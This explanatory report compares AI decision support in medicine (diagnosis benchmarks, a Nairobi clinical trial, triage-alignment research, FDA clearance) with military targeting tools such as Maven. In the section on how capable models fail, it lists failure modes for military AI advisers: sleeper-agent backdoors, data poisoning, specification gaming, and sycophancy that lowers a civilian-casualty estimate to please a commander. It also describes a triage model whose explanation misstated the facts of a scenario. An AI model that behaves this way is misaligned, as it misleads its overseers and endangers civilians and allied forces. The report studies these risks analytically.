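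The two kinds of software also make different kinds of errors. When Transpara marks harmless tissue, the radiologist knows where to look. A language model's mistake is usually a plausible sentence among correct ones, such as a claim that three reports place a commander in a building when two of them only repeat the third. The reader has to check every claim against the originals to find it, which takes up much of the time saved. If the model leaves out an important report, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. A hospital can also raise the threshold on a mammography program and know from tests how many more cancers it will miss, but a written summary has no such setting.

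### Confidence and calibration

An adviser is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A states 90% confidence every time, so it is overconfident. Model B is well calibrated, because it states 95% confidence in 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 33% in the other 40, of which 13 are right.

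Suppose models A and B each answer correctly for 70 of 100 patients, and a doctor acts on every answer given with at least 90% confidence. The doctor makes 30 mistakes with A. With B, the doctor acts on 60 answers, makes three mistakes and investigates the other 40 patients further. Only B's confidence helps the doctor decide which answers to check. Calibration alone isn't enough for this, because A would be perfectly calibrated if it gave 70% confidence every time, and the doctor still couldn't tell which answers to check.

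A language model may express confidence as a percentage, as a word such as "probably", or only through its tone. It generates the percentage like the rest of its text, so nothing guarantees that the number matches how often the model is right. A system that is well calibrated on familiar cases can also be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar cases, the experimental Air Force program was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident.

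### Results on written cases

The best-known recent comparison with doctors used o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) first tested a preview version on 143 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. Some of these cases might have been in the model's training data, but it did not do significantly worse on those published after that data ended.

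The researchers then used the records of 76 patients from an emergency department in Boston. The model and two experienced physicians each proposed diagnoses from the written record at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the proposals without knowing their source. The table shows how often the proposals included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
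|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. By the time of admission, it was ahead of the better physician by only two patients. Two physicians are a small sample, and the scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time. In a separate set of teaching cases, the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that no doctor should miss. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release that described the results as emergency room decisions. The model gave second opinions on paper and did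 not manage any patients.

Brodeur and colleagues also compared the model's estimates with those of 553 practitioners on how likely a disease was before and after a test result, across five primary care topics. The model did about as well as GPT-4, an older model, and the practitioners' estimates varied much more widely. This is encouraging, but estimating the chance that a described patient is ill is different from knowing when one's own diagnosis is wrong.

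Newer models clearly outperform doctors on some written cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them on 150 primary care cases. Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for its choice of tests and 86.6 for initial treatment, while physicians scored 66.9 and 61.2. About 4.7% of Opus's answers were rated poor or very poor, compared with 20.7% of the physicians' and 14.0% of those from Google's Gemini, so the choice of model matters a good deal. In November, Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reported that a Microsoft system had diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation.

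*KlinikeBench* (2026) is a harder kind of test because models have to find the facts themselves. They must ask the necessary questions and carry out the necessary clinical actions with software tools, as well as name the disease. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly and asked 89.9% of the required questions, but it completed the required actions in only 44.1% of cases and fully solved 29.4%. That was the best result of 31 models, which on average diagnosed 73.6% correctly and fully solved 13.4%. Grading only the diagnosis would have passed many cases in which the model skipped a step, and on a real ward that step might be the one that rules out a more serious illness.

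### Results with real patients

In October 2026, The Lancet published a study in which 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set beforehand, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the study had no comparison group and that Google's parent company paid for it. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true share that would need stopping could be as high as about 3%.

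Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, offers much stronger evidence. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care. Penda built a tool, AI Consult, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the officer's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal with a written explanation. The officer must open a red alert before continuing but can reject the advice. Choosing a colour again requires something like a classifier's threshold, which Penda had trouble setting. Early versions raised red alerts for more gaps in patients' histories than staff could have acted on.

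*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who did not, 39,849 in all. Independent physicians read the notes from a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. Every officer who answered a survey thought the tool had improved their care. But when the clinics called patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

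In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%).

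Those raw figures slightly favour the officers without AI, but after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The reversal is possible because the groups were spread unevenly over the 16 clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the other group. If patients at such a clinic did worse for reasons unrelated to the AI, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse. The adjusted result equals about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, and a small one is possible but unproven.

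Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI. The tool improved the officers' notes but produced no demonstrable change in patients' health, which is the strongest reason not to treat scores on written cases as a measure of benefit.

The low failure rate left little room for improvement, and Penda already audited its officers' work. Many patients had infections, some of which would have cleared up whatever the officer did. Officers also ignored a lot of advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed 195 completely, 573 in part and 232 not at all, and the experts thought 716 of those decisions unjustified. Since most of the advice was good, the officers' usual mistake was presumably to follow too little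 of it, whereas doctors in other experiments were misled by wrong advice.

Newer models might do better than GPT-4o, but proving it would be expensive, because detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths.

### Claude's part in the Iran war

No comparable trial exists for language models in targeting, and their role there isn't clear from public information. When the war with Iran began, Anthropic's Claude supplied the language functions of the Maven Smart System. CSIS describes tools that let users ask questions about documents they have uploaded and build their own assistants. An unnamed official told Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, told Manson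 that the models can find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. Sensors don't record intent, so an analyst has little to check such an interpretation against.

Reports conflict on Claude's role in choosing targets. The Decoder wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

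The meaning of the 1,000 figure seems to have changed as outlets repeated it. In the Washington Post report reprinted as The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), it is the number of targets that US forces struck in 24 hours with Maven's help. According to an earlier article in The Decoder, the Post reported that "the system", meaning Maven with Claude inside it, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them. But that article's summary says Claude "helped generate around 1,000 prioritized targets", and the later article leaves out the word "helped". There is therefore little evidence that Claude suggested 1,000 targets by itself.

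Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on to Maven that links other modules and simplifies the operator's work. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any language model. For this account, the article relies on Shashank Joshi, a journalist at The Economist, and it hedges its conclusion with "appears".

This is the most plausible account, but it does not make Claude's role minor. Suppose an officer asks the model which sites near a port deserve attention and gets five, each with a paragraph of reasons. The officer still selects the target, and the model has created none, but the officer no longer sees the other sites. It is unknown whether officers used Claude this way in Iran, and none of these reports establishes that it handled the record of the Minab school.

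After a dispute over the limits Anthropic sets on military use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. In spring 2026, CSIS could not tell which company's model would replace it in Maven. Palantir says its software can run many models, which makes switching convenient for buyers. But the differences between Opus and Gemini on the primary care cases suggest that error rates measured with one model would not apply to its replacement.

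### Battle plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has published some figures from a 2025 series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software and military staff competed to produce courses of action, which are plans for carrying out a task with given forces. The Air Force has not named the companies involved or said which tools used language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about such models.

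In the second experiment, DASH-2, people and software matched aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, a rate 400 times as fast, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Not all of the software's plans would have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general who briefed reporters gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day. A tired officer reading the tenth plan might miss an error that someone who knows the weapon would notice.

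The official account was more favorable. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software was about as accurate as the human teams, and adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At a minute each, one person would need 100 hours to check 6,000 solutions. In practice, staff would check only the few that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would determine which errors they could catch.

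Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account of DASH-3 in September 2025, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people made. The software took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

The 97% is the result for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the human participants in general. A fair comparison would also give the result for the average tool or the best human team. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains what made a plan valid, who judged it, or whether the judges knew where it came from. The emergency room study used blinded scorers and reported how often they disagreed.

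Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, described its other limits in an interview with Breaking Defense. The organisers deliberately chose scenarios outside the participants' normal training and put the participants under stress. One participant had two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, including tables of each weapon's chance of success, which people forgot and the best software retained. The company behind the 97% result had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use. People also had to simulate the weather by hand, although weather had caused the known errors in DASH-2. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operations. Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

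DASH is good evidence that software can combine a supplied set of facts faster than stressed people, and sometimes more reliably. It did not test target identification, because the organisers supplied the problems. A plan to bomb a school could count as viable and tactically valid if the scenario wrongly listed the school as a depot.

### Ways a capable model can fail

In a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list ways the most advanced models could fail as military advisers. The first two columns of the table follow their list, and the last is an inference from how each failure works.

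| Failure | Example in targeting | Why a routine accuracy test could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An enemy corrupts training data, and the model learns subtly wrong behaviour | Test data from the same source may be corrupted too |
| Sleeper agent | A tampered model works normally until a trigger appears, then targets allied forces | The trigger never appears in the test |
| Specification gaming | The model favours minor targets because they are easy to confirm | Easily confirmed targets raise its score |
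| Goal misgeneralisation | A model rewarded for following doctrine advises badly against irregular tactics | The test enemy behaves as doctrine expects |
| Sycophancy | The model plays down civilian deaths when a high estimate would get in the way of the mission | Testers have no preferred answer |
| Escalation | The model recommends a stronger attack than the political aims justify | The score counts only tactical success |

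Researchers have observed these failures in experiments, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite no case from a war. Their evidence for escalation, for example, comes from simulated nuclear crises. Armies can therefore use the list to learn what to look for, but not to estimate how often these failures happen.

Sycophancy is the failure that most clearly separates a language model from a classifier. A mammography program gives the same score whatever the radiologist hopes to find. But a commander who asks a language model, "Can we keep expected casualties under ten?" reveals the answer they want. If the estimate then drops from 14 to 9 with no new information about the building, the answer has shifted toward what the commander wanted, and an officer who sees only the final estimate can't know this.

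According to the memo, people also more readily accept output that fits their expectations, and they may gradually leave the reasoning to the system. Advice in prose probably makes both more likely, because a well-argued paragraph leaves the reader less to work out than a bare score does.

### What the medical cases have that a target file lacks

Medical tests use cases whose answers are known. The journal's cases come with a diagnosis, and researchers can look up what the emergency patients turned out to have. A targeting staff often never learns what was in a building, so it cannot calculate a figure like the 67.1% at triage. It also cannot measure calibration, such as whether a model that is "90% sure" is right nine times in ten, because that requires establishing the truth about a good number of those cases.

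Test cases also contain the facts needed to solve them. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians carefully clean up many medical test cases, which may overstate how well models handle messier data. The *KlinikeBench* results suggest that much can go wrong when the model has to do more of the work itself. In targeting, the decisive fact may be in a file the model cannot reach, as with the 2019 note about the Minab school, and the model can still write a coherent case for attack from the files it has.

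Difficult cases in medical journals nearly always involve a disease, because the journals would not publish them otherwise. A model can therefore do well on these cases by always naming the most likely disease. In targeting, most buildings in a city contain nothing to attack, but a model asked for its five best candidates will tend to name five.

Finally, an enemy can plant false information in some of the sources a military model uses, whereas nobody wrote the patient's file to deceive the reader. Maven reportedly draws on open sources, which may include social media posts that hint at where enemy forces are, and in the IAPS memo's example, a model combines such posts with satellite images and intercepted messages. An enemy could invent twenty residents who complain online about soldiers at the wrong warehouse for less than the cost of one decoy tank, and a summary that cites "multiple local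 reports" would make them look like independent witnesses.

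## Battlefield triage: medical decision support under combat conditions

A medic triaging wounded soldiers and an officer choosing targets both have little time and incomplete information, and engineers probably tested their software in calmer conditions. But the medic wants to help the people the decision affects. The medic can usually examine them, they seldom have a reason to mislead anyone, and a hospital will often find out later what was wrong with them. Comparing the two can therefore help show which problems of military decision support come from combat and which come from the intent to attack.

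### Why medics disagree

Triage means deciding whom to treat first when there are too many patients to treat at once. Military medics commonly sort casualties into four groups: immediate, delayed, minimal (those with minor injuries) and expectant (those who will probably die even with treatment). Civilian hospitals sometimes must triage too. After the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert, a single hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, 2025).

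Suppose a medic has half an hour, enough to treat either one badly wounded soldier, A, or two less badly wounded soldiers, B and C. Treatment would raise A's chance of survival from 10% to 60%, and that of B and C from 60% to 90% each. The expected number of survivors is

treat A: 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8

treat B and C: 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.9

A medic who wants to save as many lives as possible treats casualties B and C, while one who puts the greatest need first treats casualty A, who will almost certainly die otherwise. Both choices are defensible, and the medics would disagree even if they knew every probability exactly.

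Other disagreements are about facts. If treatment raised A's chance to 75%, treating A would save 1.95 people on average, and both medics would choose A. Software that improves the estimates can settle this kind of disagreement.

### The Army's haemorrhage index

Bleeding is the leading cause of death on the battlefield, according to *APPRAISE-HRI* (2023), which describes the development of a US Army algorithm of the same name. The algorithm, which now runs in a smartphone app, takes heart rate and blood pressure readings from a portable monitor, discards unreliable data and assigns the casualty to one of three risk levels. It uses a form of linear regression, which is far simpler than the neural networks used to analyze mammograms or drone video.

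The Army validated the app with data from 5,895 trauma patients, 543 of whom had haemorrhagic injuries. Innolitics, which reproduces US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data, gives a likelihood ratio for each level, which is the share of bleeding patients who were at that level divided by the share of other patients who were. Multiplying the odds of haemorrhage before the reading by this ratio gives the odds after it. In the study, the odds before the reading were 543 to 5,352, or about 0.10. A level III result raises them to about 0.70, a probability of 41%.

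| Risk level | Likelihood ratio (95% confidence interval) | Chance of haemorrhage if 9% have one, as in the study | Chance if 30% have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low) | 0.18 (0.12–0.26) | 1.8% | 7% |
| II (average) | 0.70 (0.63–0.76) | 6.6% | 23% |
| III (high) | 6.88 (6.04–7.84) | 41% | 75% |

The 30% figure is invented and represents a group with more severe injuries. In such a group, about one in 14 casualties at level I would have a haemorrhage, so a medic could not safely ignore casualties at that level.

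The patients were in emergency departments or on their way to one of eight medical centres, not on a battlefield. Blast wounds, tourniquets and long waits could change how well blood pressure indicates bleeding. The study also defined haemorrhage partly by whether the patient received a transfusion, so its ground truth depends partly on doctors' decisions. Still, the Army has tested this app better than developers have tested most such models. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* cites a review of 25 models for predicting haemorrhage and transfusion, most of which lacked external validation.

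The FDA cleared the app on 5 April 2024, according to entry *K233249* in a database of FDA clearances. The U.S. Army's *Vital Signs* reports that it was the first AI-enabled software from the defence department to get FDA clearance. The app is for screening US service members, not for diagnosing them or directing treatment. Clearance lets the U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command license the app for military use, but medics may not carry it yet.

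Other tools for casualties are further from use. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes ATRACT, a British project to assess casualties from a drone, and notes that nobody will deploy the current version. *ATRACT* (2026) emphasises that the system should support human decision-makers and not act as a fully autonomous agent. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) makes a similar commitment for a system tested in the DARPA Triage Challenge.

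### Matching an expert's choices

The haemorrhage index could improve the estimates for A, B and C, but it could not settle whether the medic should save the most lives or put the greatest need first. In the Moment, a programme run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), deals with disagreements about such priorities. Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm* explains that developers have no ground truth to train on where triage has no right answer.

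DARPA's In the Moment programme uses trusted people as the standard for its algorithms. Researchers measure a person's attributes, such as risk tolerance, build an algorithm whose choices match them, and test whether the person then delegates more decisions to it. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as the willingness to delegate and describes an alignment score for how closely the person and algorithm match. DARPA's aim goes beyond decision support to algorithms that can take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities" (quoted by Smith and colleagues), which means deciding without a person.

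Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested whether instructions could steer language models in this way. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the possible choices as high or low on one of six attributes:

- protocol focus, or sticking to the rules
- fairness, or treating people alike whatever their group or past actions
- risk aversion, or preferring outcomes that vary less
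- continuing care, or staying with the current patient
- moral desert, or favouring patients who have behaved well
- utilitarianism, or doing the most good for the group

In one scenario, an ambulance worker has just loaded a wounded man. The worker then learns that the man is an armed robber and that the clerk he shot is inside the shop in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for one patient. Taking the robber counts as high continuing care, and unloading him to take the clerk counts as low.

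The researchers described the desired attribute in the model's instructions. For low fairness, the instructions included "your reasoning should reflect your prejudices". Because a model's answers vary, they also tried asking each question ten times, five with the desired setting and five with its opposite. Each option's score was the number of times the model chose it under the desired setting minus the number of times it chose it under the opposite. Suppose the aim is high continuing care. If the model chooses the robber in four of the five answers under that setting and two of the five under its opposite, his score is 4 − 2 = 2. The clerk's is 1 − 3 = −2, so the model's final choice is the robber.

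The table shows how often the models made the choice labelled with the desired setting. In each cell, the first figure is for high settings and the second is for low settings.

| Model | No attribute given | Attribute described | Attribute described, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 49% / 51% | 80% / 76% | 83% / 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% / 46% | 73% / 64% | 81% / 85% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% / 45% | 69% / 55% | 75% / 75% |
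| Falcon 7B | 61% / 39% | 58% / 39% | 47% / 49% |

A model with no information about the desired setting averages about 50%, because any choice that matches the high setting is wrong for the low one. Compared with that baseline, three of the models followed their instructions well, but Falcon did not follow them at all.

These figures measure how well the models followed instructions. The test did not compare the models' choices with those of real medics or count survivors. The people who wrote the scenarios assigned the labels, which they meant to be obvious to a human reader, and at least one colleague reviewed them. Some attributes had very few scenarios, with only three for protocol focus.

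The models' explanations also need to be read with caution. In another scenario, a medic can treat six casualties together with an inexperienced colleague, giving all six a moderate chance of survival, or treat three alone, giving those three a high chance, and leave the other three to the colleague with a low chance. Llama 2 13B, instructed to avoid risk, chose to split the patients. Its explanation claimed that treating them together would probably lower overall survival. The scenario does not state this, so a medic who read only the explanation would wrongly think the facts had determined the choice.

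Newer models were not clearly easier to steer. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on the same scenarios, with a described attribute and no voting. The models averaged 66% to 75%, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, got 74%. A model built to judge human values reached 83%. In the paper's demonstration, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. A model without special instructions treated the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. With a high setting for moral desert, it treated the other person. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which uses the same six attributes, calls the high and low settings "target biases", which is perhaps a more accurate name.

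Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, separate the judging from the choosing. The language model only scores each option on each attribute, from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then picks the option closest to the user's profile:

distance = √(sum of (option's score − user's score)²)

This example applies the method to soldiers A, B and C, using invented scores. The medic who wants to save the most lives has a profile of 0.8 for lives saved and 0.4 for greatest need. The medic who puts need first has a profile of 0.5 for lives saved and 0.8 for greatest need.

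| Option | Lives saved | Greatest need | Distance from the "most lives" medic | Distance from the "greatest need" medic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Treat B and C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The same software chooses B and C for one medic and A for the other, matching its user both times. A reader can also see which score produced the choice, which is harder with a paragraph of reasons. Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions and chatbot answers, not on triage. However, Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a similar design in the company's own triage work for DARPA.

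### Whether people delegate more

People seem to trust an algorithm more when it decides as they would, but the effect is modest and was hard to detect. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) first tested 32 medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, and found that this alignment did not significantly predict trust. They then cut each scenario to six questions, added a score for injury severity and changed how they modelled each person's choices. In the next study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for the attribute of saving the most lives, but not reliably for preserving quality of life. When they rescored the same data by another method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

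Each of these changes had a sensible reason, such as too few questions per attribute. But a team that tries several ways of scoring has several chances to get a positive result, so the quality-of-life finding needs to be confirmed with new participants.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. The correlation between alignment and trust was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Participants chose an aligned algorithm over a baseline one 85% of the time, but they had to pick one of the two. A medic who prefers one algorithm to another may still want to make the decision herself or leave it to a colleague.

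DARPA wants to raise the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%, according to Kitware. More delegation is good only if the algorithm is trustworthy. In the pilot study by Smith and colleagues, 263 people without medical training rated their trust in decision-makers that had made either the same choice as they had or the opposite one. Agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87%. Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped most when the participant and decision-maker already agreed, but their regression does not support this. Its estimates point slightly in the opposite direction, and the differences could be due to chance.

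### Agreement is not correctness

A medic who cannot attend to everyone might reasonably prefer to delegate to an AI system with priorities similar to their own. *Position*, a 2026 paper, argues that high-stakes AI should reason similarly to its users.

If a medic tends to underestimate how badly quiet patients are bleeding, an algorithm that copies the medic perfectly will make the same mistake, get a perfect alignment score and probably win the medic's trust. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that the algorithm may give patients with severe disabilities a lower priority if its user cares strongly about quality of life.

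Matching an algorithm to a medic also makes it less useful as an independent check, because the more closely it follows the medic's judgment, the less likely it is to catch the medic's errors.

Some human priorities are also not worth copying. McVay and colleagues' study covers, among other attributes, how far people favour casualties from their own military unit and how far they consider a patient's moral responsibility for the situation. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. Measuring whether medics depart from that rule is useful, but software that matched medics who do would break it too. Cohn and colleagues accept that doctrine and ethics must limit personalisation.

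Even without a single right answer, researchers can test whether the algorithm estimates survival accurately, whether it ever breaks the rules on medical priority, and whether it changes its choice when only an irrelevant detail changes. Kitware already uses a physiology simulator to create artificial patients. A simulator of this kind could also estimate how many patients would die under each profile, so that a medic could compare profiles before delegating to one.

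### From triage to other military decisions

DARPA had military decisions beyond triage in mind from the start. Its announcement, reproduced in CSIAC's *Developing Algorithms That Make Decisions Aligned With Human Experts*, gives the example of two experienced military leaders who make different tactical decisions in the same situation. Cohn and colleagues write that their principles extend to command and control and to rules of engagement, but their experiments covered only triage. DARPA originally planned to move on to mass-casualty events (DARPA, 2023), but Kitware reports that the second phase extends the work to cybersecurity.

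*American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* summarises concerns about using AI for triage, including biased data and situations unlike any in the training data. Hu and colleagues warn that malicious users could steer models towards harmful ends.

The case for extending the method to target selection is weak. In the triage scenarios, the researchers supply the facts and only the priorities are in dispute. In targeting, the decisive question is often factual, such as whether the building in Minab was a school, and the answer does not depend on anyone's tolerance for risk. An algorithm matched to the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings about old intelligence would have bypassed them too, and according to the programme's results, those commanders would have been somewhat more inclined to trust it.

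The need for speed is also a weaker reason to rely on an algorithm in targeting than in triage. Casualties may die within minutes if nobody decides whom to treat, so even an imperfect algorithm could be better than waiting. When the target is a building, staff can usually look again before deciding whether to bomb it. Incoming missiles and some moving targets are exceptions.

Proportionality is a better candidate, because reasonable commanders can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much civilian harm an advantage justifies. Software that had to display its priorities might at least make that judgement visible. Suppose it were set to allow five expected civilian deaths to destroy one rocket launcher. A lawyer could see that number and object before the attack, whereas a perfect alignment score would show only that the commander would have accepted the same five deaths.

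## How the systems are tested and cleared for use

The US Army needed clearance from the FDA, a civilian agency that neither buys nor uses the software, before it could license its app for detecting haemorrhage in soldiers for military use. No outside agency has to clear the Maven Smart System before officers use it to choose targets, so the Pentagon alone judges whether that software can tell a depot from a school.

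### From claim to clinic

American regulators start with a diagnostic tool's intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the software does, which patients it is for, and who will operate it. ScreenPoint sells Transpara as an aid to radiologists who read mammograms. Selling the same software as a replacement for the radiologist would be a new intended use and would require different evidence.

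Most AI devices take a route called 510(k). The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and any technical differences raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. A low- or moderate-risk device with nothing comparable on the market takes a route called De Novo. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

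Makers of image-reading software typically test it on cases that weren't used to train it, with cancers confirmed by biopsy. Some also have radiologists read the same images with and without the software. The FDA then publishes a summary, so anyone can look up how many cancers Transpara detects at each threshold.

The weakness of clearance by equivalence is that it compares a product with another product. The FDA can clear one program because it is accurate, a second because it resembles the first, and a third because it resembles the second, without anyone showing that patients end up healthier. Most cleared AI devices have not been tested in a randomised trial that measured patients' health. Transpara is unusual in having been tested in the MASAI trial, which the FDA did not require for clearance. The lack of trials matters because a tool can improve clinical officers' notes without a demonstrable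 effect on their patients, as the one that Penda Health tested in Nairobi did.

Software also changes after clearance. A maker normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but since 2022 the law has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. A company might propose to retrain its model on images from a new brand of scanner and release the new version only if sensitivity stays above a stated minimum.

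The maker of a medical device generally has 30 days to report any death or serious injury that the device may have contributed to. It must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. The FDA publishes many of these reports and can order a recall, though companies usually recall products voluntarily. This reporting system works better for a pump that stops than for software that overlooks a tumour, because a radiologist who agreed with the software has no reason to suspect it. When the cancer appears a year later, it may not be connected with the software's failure to mark it.

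### Advice that a doctor can check

Much clinical decision support never goes through this process. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some of it out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
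- Its recommendations go to health professionals, not to patients.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software.

Transpara fails the first condition. A program that compares prescriptions with a patient's allergy list and shows the entry behind each warning can meet all four.

In 2022 the FDA interpreted the conditions narrowly, so software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options generally still counted as a device. The agency relaxed this in January 2026. Its revised guidance says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the other conditions hold. This is sensible, since a program should not have to invent a second option to avoid regulation. But it relies more on the doctor's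 review, and in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, cited sources did not reliably protect physicians from the model's errors.

The boundary is also hard to police from outside. The original Epic sepsis model, for instance, reached hospitals without FDA clearance.

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls at least into class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, so an independent organisation called a notified body must examine it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. The Act does not apply to systems used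 exclusively for military purposes.

### From contract to command post

The contract for a targeting tool partly defines what the tool is for, as a statement of intended use does for a medical device. But the use of one such tool, Maven, kept growing, from drone video to budgeting. A medical company that expanded a product this way would have to ask at each step whether its existing clearance still covered it.

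The supplier tests targeting software first, and then the military tries it in exercises. Some of this testing is diligent. The XVIII Airborne Corps, for example, regularly retests its recognition algorithms. But the organisation that wants the tool also judges whether it works, and it keeps most of the results secret.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to deal with this conflict of interest. Its staff are independent of the people who buy a weapon, and they report on whether it works in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from more than 90 people to about 46, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

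Meanwhile, adoption has sped up. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. It aims to give the military the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and it sets up a board that can waive internal requirements, including some on testing. The strategy says outright that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using models that are imperfectly aligned with their users' intentions.

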